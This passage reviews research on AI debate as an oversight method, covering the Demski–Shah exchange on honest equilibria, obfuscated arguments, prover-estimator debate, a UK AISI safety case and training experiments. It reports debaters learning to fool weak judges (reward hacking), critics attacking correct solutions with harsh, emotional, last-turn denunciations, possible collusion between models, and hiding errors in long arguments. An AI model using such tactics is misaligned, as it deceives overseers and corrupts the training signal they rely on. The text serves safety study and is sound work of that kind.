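Demski conceded that zero-sum debate has an honest equilibrium, in which the first player tells the truth and the second concedes. If they answer simultaneously, both tell the truth and draw. He had assumed that simultaneous debaters would avoid giving the same answer because neither could then win, but he had missed that a draw is better than a loss.

But Demski considered the equilibrium very weak. If a liar can always find another pseudo-defeater, the second player does no worse by lying, because the back-and-forth ends in a tie on average. A debater who lied only to avoid conceding would do as well as a fully honest one, and better once opponents started missing some of the lies. Shah replied that the tie disappears if some honest arguments have no pseudo-defeater, because the liar will then sometimes have no answer.

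Demski's scoring was supposed to make such lies unprofitable, but Shah pointed out that the 2-point penalty can protect an opening lie by silencing the honest critic. Even if an honest refutation is sure to convince the judge, the liar may then overturn it with a pseudo-defeater. If this succeeds with probability $q$, and we ignore the chance that the debate stops first, the refutation is worth

$$1-2q.$$

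At $q=0.6$, refuting the lie is worth −0.2 points and conceding is worth 0, so the second player should concede, and the lie goes unchallenged. With a zero-sum penalty of 1, the same refutation would be worth +0.4, and the second player would make it.

Changing the penalty to another number $L$ doesn't remove the problem. An honest refutation is worth making only if $q<1/L$. If an opponent refutes a convincing lie with probability $r$, the penalty deters the lie only if $r>1/L$. A suitable $L$ therefore exists only when $q<r$, so the penalty can work only if lies already get refuted more often than honest statements.

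Demski called Shah's example "really bad" for his proposal. With a penalty of 2, $q$ has to be below one half in every case, which he thought was a demanding requirement. At first he hoped that a liar would not attack the honest reply for fear of being refuted again, which would keep $q$ low. Shah asked why that fear wouldn't apply equally in the zero-sum game, and why anyone should assume that the debaters were already honest enough for it to work. Demski answered that his analysis had not been very good, and that his only reason for the assumption was that people usually try to argue for it when discussing debate.

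Demski was less worried by another commenter's point that non-zero-sum games may encourage debaters to collude. He thought this concern treated the training process too much like a person. If training rewards each move in a prisoner's dilemma only for its immediate result, the system learns to defect. Collusion could still arise if a trained network developed goals of its own and planned ahead to achieve them, but he thought researchers would need more general methods to prevent that.

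### When every argument has a convincing reply

Shah then made a broader argument that applies to any scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts. If every argument, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge, and the debaters are good enough to find it, then honest and dishonest statements are interchangeable to a debater, because both convince the judge and both lose to the next reply. Every honest strategy then has an equivalent that sometimes lies, so no such scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah suspected that in this case either the second player would concede to whatever the first player said, or the players would refute each other until the debate stopped and the last speaker won.

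This objection is stronger than the one about $q$ because it doesn't depend on particular numbers. Demski had assumed that every dishonest argument has an honest defeater and that no honest argument has one. But the judge can't tell which defeaters are honest. Shah concluded that at least some good arguments must have no convincing reply, unless the AI systems learn the difference between good and bad arguments from something other than debate.

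Demski agreed that, for sufficiently smart players, nothing would distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, but he was still reluctant to assume that some arguments have no convincing reply. He thought that for almost any claim, there may well be a text that would persuade a given person of it, and he had no strong reason to believe that people are harder to manipulate than that. He described this as a conservative assumption, not something he was sure of.

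That left little need for the special scoring, which Demski had introduced to stop a dishonest player from arguing forever. If a dishonest player can always find something convincing to say, there is no particular reason for the game to settle on honesty, whatever the scores. If convincing lies run out or are hard enough to find, something other than the scoring should already stop the player from going on forever. Demski concluded that the situation would have to be "pretty weird" for his scoring to be useful. He edited *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* to say that he had not given much of an argument for preferring the scoring.

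Demski's fallback was that lies might exist for every occasion but still be harder to find than honest replies. This is a claim about training, not equilibrium. Training changes a neural network in many small gradient descent steps, each of which makes whatever was just rewarded a little more likely. A debater that is already honest may tell its first lies badly, lose points for them, and go back to honesty before it gets better at lying. To avoid being pushed back to honesty, Demski wrote, it would have to invent "the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step". Shah agreed that someone could argue along these lines that debate would lead to honest behaviour in practice.

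Even so, Demski trusted debate somewhat less after the discussion, for two reasons. First, he had not recognised that the claim of an honest equilibrium requires that no misleading replies exist, and he thought this applied to ordinary debate as well as to his own version. Second, the claim about training avoids that requirement but rests on assumptions he thought would be hard to gain confidence in. That claim also seems least secure for more capable debaters, where people would most want to rely on it, because they can presumably find lies that weaker ones would miss.

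### Flaws that people can't recognise or sit through

Several shorter comments were about the judge. One commenter pointed out that to explain a flaw, someone has to describe it simply enough for a person to understand, and that person has to see that the description fits the argument. The hypothesis that there are no indescribable hellworlds supports only the first. For example, a judge may understand what circular reasoning is and still be unable to tell whether a two-hundred-page proof is circular. Demski needs both, because his judge awards points only for objections that seem decisive.

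Another reader doubted that good objections would lead to good decisions. People may ask a debate-trained system how much a policy would improve some measure, rather than whether to adopt it. Unless the rules reward debaters for challenging the question, the system could answer accurately even if the policy would do terrible damage elsewhere.

A more pessimistic commenter imagined a person with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical test. The person has two superintelligent tutors, one trying to raise their score and the other to lower it, and doesn't know which is which. The commenter expected the person to do badly, because well-chosen half-truths easily disrupt a fragile understanding. This is only a thought experiment, and the tutors don't have to answer each other's claims as debaters do. But it describes a judge who could follow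 each explanation separately and still end up confused.

The same commenter observed that refuting a misleading argument often takes longer than making it. Someone else asked what would happen if this were true at every step. One debater speaks for 10 minutes, the other needs 20 to explain why that was wrong, and the first needs 40 to answer, with each reply taking twice as long as the last. Each speech might describe an exception to the previous one and explain why it had sounded convincing. Every bad argument in such a debate would have a flaw that could be explained, as Demski assumed, but the tenth speech would last more than 85 hours.

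## Whether a judge can trust long arguments, and what later research found

One commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* thought that a judge who doesn't trust unchecked claims, like Demski's, would get almost nothing useful from a long argument. The commenter reasoned that the judge could safely trust unchecked claims if false ones were rare, so if the judge can't trust them, false claims must be fairly common. A few can ruin a whole argument tree. For example, if each claim has a 1% chance of being false, a tree of 500 claims has less than a 1% chance of having no errors. People would have to run an enormous number of debates to get one good answer. The commenter asked whether Demski saw debate only as a way to find out that AI systems give bad answers.

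Demski replied that he wanted good answers too, but had claimed them only for NP-like questions, whose explanations stay short. He wanted the judge to be able to give an honest opinion throughout training, including early on, when both debaters may be lying. But he didn't want the judge to assume that debaters lie.

### Two kinds of honesty

Demski thought he and the commenter might mean different things by "honest", so he defined two kinds of honesty. A statement is "a-honest" if no immediate honest reply would make the judge stop believing it. It is "b-honest" if the judge would still believe it after a full honest debate. Both definitions are recursive, because the replies must be honest in the same sense as the statement.

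The difference matters for errors that take many steps to expose. If a debater proposes a route through several cities and gets one distance wrong, the opponent can point this out in one reply, but no single reply can expose a false total in the prime-counting debate. A judge who expects debaters to be a-honest but not b-honest can therefore believe the route if nobody objects to it, but cannot believe the total on that basis.

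Demski thought that training could produce a-honesty one statement at a time. If honest objections to false opening statements are fairly easy to find, debaters soon learn to open honestly. For the same reason, they then learn to give honest first replies, then honest replies to those. He saw no similar way to build up b-honesty, because exposing a false total is rewarded only if the rest of the debate is already reliable. Until then, liars can learn to push the contradiction further down the tree. The judge then has good reason to distrust everyone, which weakens the training signal even more.

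Demski's plan was to train for a-honesty first, with an unaided judge. Once people were confident the debaters had learned it, they would freeze those debaters and let the judge consult them while training the next version. A judge with this help can verify more statements and recognise subtler objections. The new debaters might lie for a while as they tried to exploit the change, but Demski expected them to become honest again by the stronger judge's standard. After enough repetitions, the judge might be able to trust answers that depend on very large trees.

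The commenter had objected that a judge who consults other debates is trusting unchecked claims again. Demski agreed that the problems were similar, and that nobody should try this before the debaters were a-honest. He had no training procedure that would make them a-honest.

The commenter who had suggested cross-examination as a remedy for never-ending argument trees added that it could handle very large trees only if the debaters had unlimited computing power. The commenter doubted that debate between realistic debaters could supervise anything outside NP, because of obfuscated arguments.

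### Errors that neither debater can find

An obfuscated argument is a long argument containing an error that neither debater can locate. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in the same month as Demski's essay, using the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. The honest debater shows that the number has prime factors by running a standard test and proving that the test is reliable. The liar picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding out where the factors are, and neither debater can do that.

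The liar can answer the honest proof in the same way, by saying that one of its steps must be wrong but nobody can tell which. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They worried more about arguments where both sides look alike.

A liar can defend a false claim F with a long argument whose false step is hard to find. The liar picks a related claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and argues for F in two steps: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Exactly one of these steps is false. If A is false, it's the first, and if A is true, it's the second, since F is false. A debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which step to attack. The liar can split each step in two the same way, which gives four claims,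 one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding the false one.

Barnes and Christiano came across such arguments in their experiments with human debaters. The team wanted attentive judges who would still find the physics hard, so it recruited people online who had answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. Debaters could ask a separate person what a question meant, so that debates wouldn't turn into arguments about wording.

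As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. In one argument tree, two subquestions, both answered "yes", supported the dishonest answer "It speeds up", and each had further subquestions below it. Near the top of these trees, nobody could tell which half contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easier way to find it than checking every claim.

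Honest arguments can also be long. One honest tree about icebergs had more than 20 claims and had reached something checkable in only one branch. In both cases, the judge sees much the same thing:

| | Long honest argument | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| The debater defending it | "Each step is very likely correct." | "Each step is very likely correct." |
| The opponent | "A step is wrong, but I can't find it." | "A step is wrong, but I can't find it." |
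| A step checked at random | Always correct | Almost always correct |

Someone suggested letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to defend to a layperson. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another won't.

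The evidence that liars can hide errors in complex arguments is suggestive. Barnes told Filan in 2021 that her team had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and concluded that a practised liar could produce more. She was still pessimistic, and thought the problem made debate significantly less powerful than they had hoped. Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, noted that iterated amplification has the same weakness, since its subquestions can also hide an error. He was unsure whether this would matter in practice.

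Obfuscated arguments are a problem for Demski even if his main assumption is true. Anyone who knew where the flaw in such an argument was could point to the false step, and the judge might understand at once. But Demski also needs a debater to find the flaw, and neither debater can. The honest debater can only say that some step must be wrong. If the judge accepts this as a defeater, a liar can use it against any long honest argument. If the judge rejects it, the obfuscated argument stands.

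Demski's restriction to short explanations offers some protection, because a debater can check every step of a short argument. A reader of *Debate update* made a similar proposal, in which each debater writes out a full argument in advance and the other searches it for mistakes. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can solve only problems in P, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who may use random numbers. The OpenAI team had hoped to go far beyond NP, but this limit is close to the range Demski had claimed for his own game.

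That range may leave out many questions that matter. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from June 2024, makes the related point that a computation that is short for an AI may be too long for the AI to write out in a form people can judge. Debate then has to explore a small part of the long version, and obfuscated arguments exploit this limit.

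### Making the liar find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, presents new rules meant to deal with the problem. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find the false step and only has to say how likely each step is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

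1. The prover splits the question into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate moves to that subclaim, which the prover splits in the same way, until they reach something the judge can check.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the older rules, the opponent has to pick one to attack and will probably pick a true one. Under the new rules, the estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong, but can't do so without knowing which subclaim is false.

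The prover could obfuscate again one level down, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras calculate that with $q$ subclaims at each level, the estimator's probability would then be off by at most $1/q^2$, or 0.01 when $q$ is ten. The general version gives rewards in every round. The estimator's probabilities can differ from the true ones as long as the prover lacks the computing power to tell the difference.

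In the newer game, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent uses. In the older games, a liar could use little computation to create a problem that the honest side had no feasible way to solve. The guarantee depends on the answer being stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't change it much.

This is needed because small doubts add up over a long argument. Suppose an honest argument has 1,000 independent steps, all true, and fails if any one of them is false. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true, each estimate is almost right, but together they imply only a 37% chance that the whole argument holds. The prover can't win much by objecting that 99.9% should have been 100%. Such small doubts wouldn't greatly lower the estimate for a stable argument, for example one whose conclusion is supported by several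 independent lines of evidence.

Prover-estimator debate still requires a question to have a tree of subclaims, and it also requires that tree to be stable. Its solution to the obfuscation problem therefore depends on factored cognition, the hypothesis Demski wanted to do without. It also doesn't address his concern about manipulation, because the judge at the bottom of the tree still has to get the answer right.

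The theory also assumes that debaters play well, which they have to learn through training. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory's assumptions and still found the incentives misaligned in practice.

### What a safety case would need from training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company would train the agent through debate and then have to defend four claims:

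1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The first claim needs the exploration guarantees mentioned earlier and evidence that training has settled on good play. For the third, the company would keep training the agent while it was in use. The fourth limits the argument to work in which no single mistake is disastrous.

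The second claim is closest to Demski's concerns. UK AISI gave two conditions for it. First, debaters must not be able to win with obfuscated arguments. The sketch tries to ensure this with prover-estimator debate and its stability assumption. Second, human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions people actually judge.

Demski's fallback was that training might not discover good lies, but UK AISI's safety case requires training to explore thoroughly enough to find the best strategies. If the best strategy is a convincing lie, thorough exploration makes the debaters more likely to find it. The safety case therefore can't rely on lies being hard to discover, so it depends more on the condition on human judgments.

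### Experiments with AI debaters

Researchers can't easily measure whether debate improves answers that nobody can check. As *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains, they usually test whether debate can bring a non-expert up to the level of an expert. This favours tasks with known answers, such as maths and code. The experiments therefore provide more evidence about whether debaters can manipulate a judge than about errors that nobody can find.

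Early attempts to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. More recent experiments have tested whether debate also improves a trained model's answers.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, described work at Google DeepMind on training with feedback from an AI judge. A model called Alice solved competition maths problems, a model called Bob criticised the solutions, and a language model judged whether Alice was right. When Alice was trained with the same judge but without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's true accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice was learning to fool the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. With Bob, Alice's accuracy rose to a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about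 45% of the gap between the best accuracy without Bob and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers.

Bob did not become honest. He wrote in bold and capital letters and told the judge that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Alice's accuracy eventually collapsed in preliminary runs where Bob could write as much as he liked, so the team limited the length of his visible criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest, because after training they use only Alice's first answer. Demski, by contrast, wanted both sides to be honest. The result suggests that good first answers don't require honest critics, although the length limit may also stop Bob from explaining subtle flaws.

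Brown-Cohen and Kenton were more cautious about collusion. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try to win, and models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to start with models that don't collude and train them in a way that never rewards them for starting to. This resembles Demski's answer to the same worry.

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (2026), by a separate team, reports the same behaviour. The team trained copies of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight language model, to propose and criticise solutions to maths problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They compared debate with "consultancy", in which a model argues for its answer without an opponent, and with training on the correct answers. Proposals improved more with debate than with consultancy, but less than with the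 correct answers. When Qwen itself was the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart because that judge was almost always right to begin with.

In the longer version of the debate, the weaker judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The proposals kept improving despite this. The team called the results "signs-of-life" because the published curves came from a single random seed and the team had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for consultancy.

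The critic's attacks are pseudo-defeaters, and it learned them quickly in training. This counts against Demski's hope that convincing lies would be hard to find during training, at least when the judge is weak. The evidence is indirect, because Demski imagined a debater that was already honest, while this critic was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, even correct ones.

As one fix, the team suggested penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer exposes a criticism as spurious. This resembles Demski's scoring and may likewise discourage honest critics. The team also suggested having both sides make their final statements simultaneously, which would remove the advantage of speaking last.

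Because training is expensive, *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximated it by generating several candidate statements and keeping the most successful one. Choosing from ten candidates was enough to raise accuracy by 20–40% and, in some cases, to fool the judge. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, with weaker open-weight models as judges, and the tasks covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

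*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* reports that when selection led to answers that exploited the judge's weaknesses, adding rounds of debate reduced the problem. This somewhat supports Demski's view that later rounds can correct a judge's mistakes. But improving both the proposer and the critic worked no better, within the margin of error, than improving the proposer against a fixed critic. The results showed no sign that each side's improvement forces the other to improve, which is the usual argument for debate.

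How much debate helps also depends on the judge's capability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal compared debate with consultancy on code, logic and maths. Debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. It did better, for example, when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro. In these pairs the judge was only somewhat weaker than the debaters. Demski's informal calculation likewise relied on a judge with some ability to tell truth from lies.
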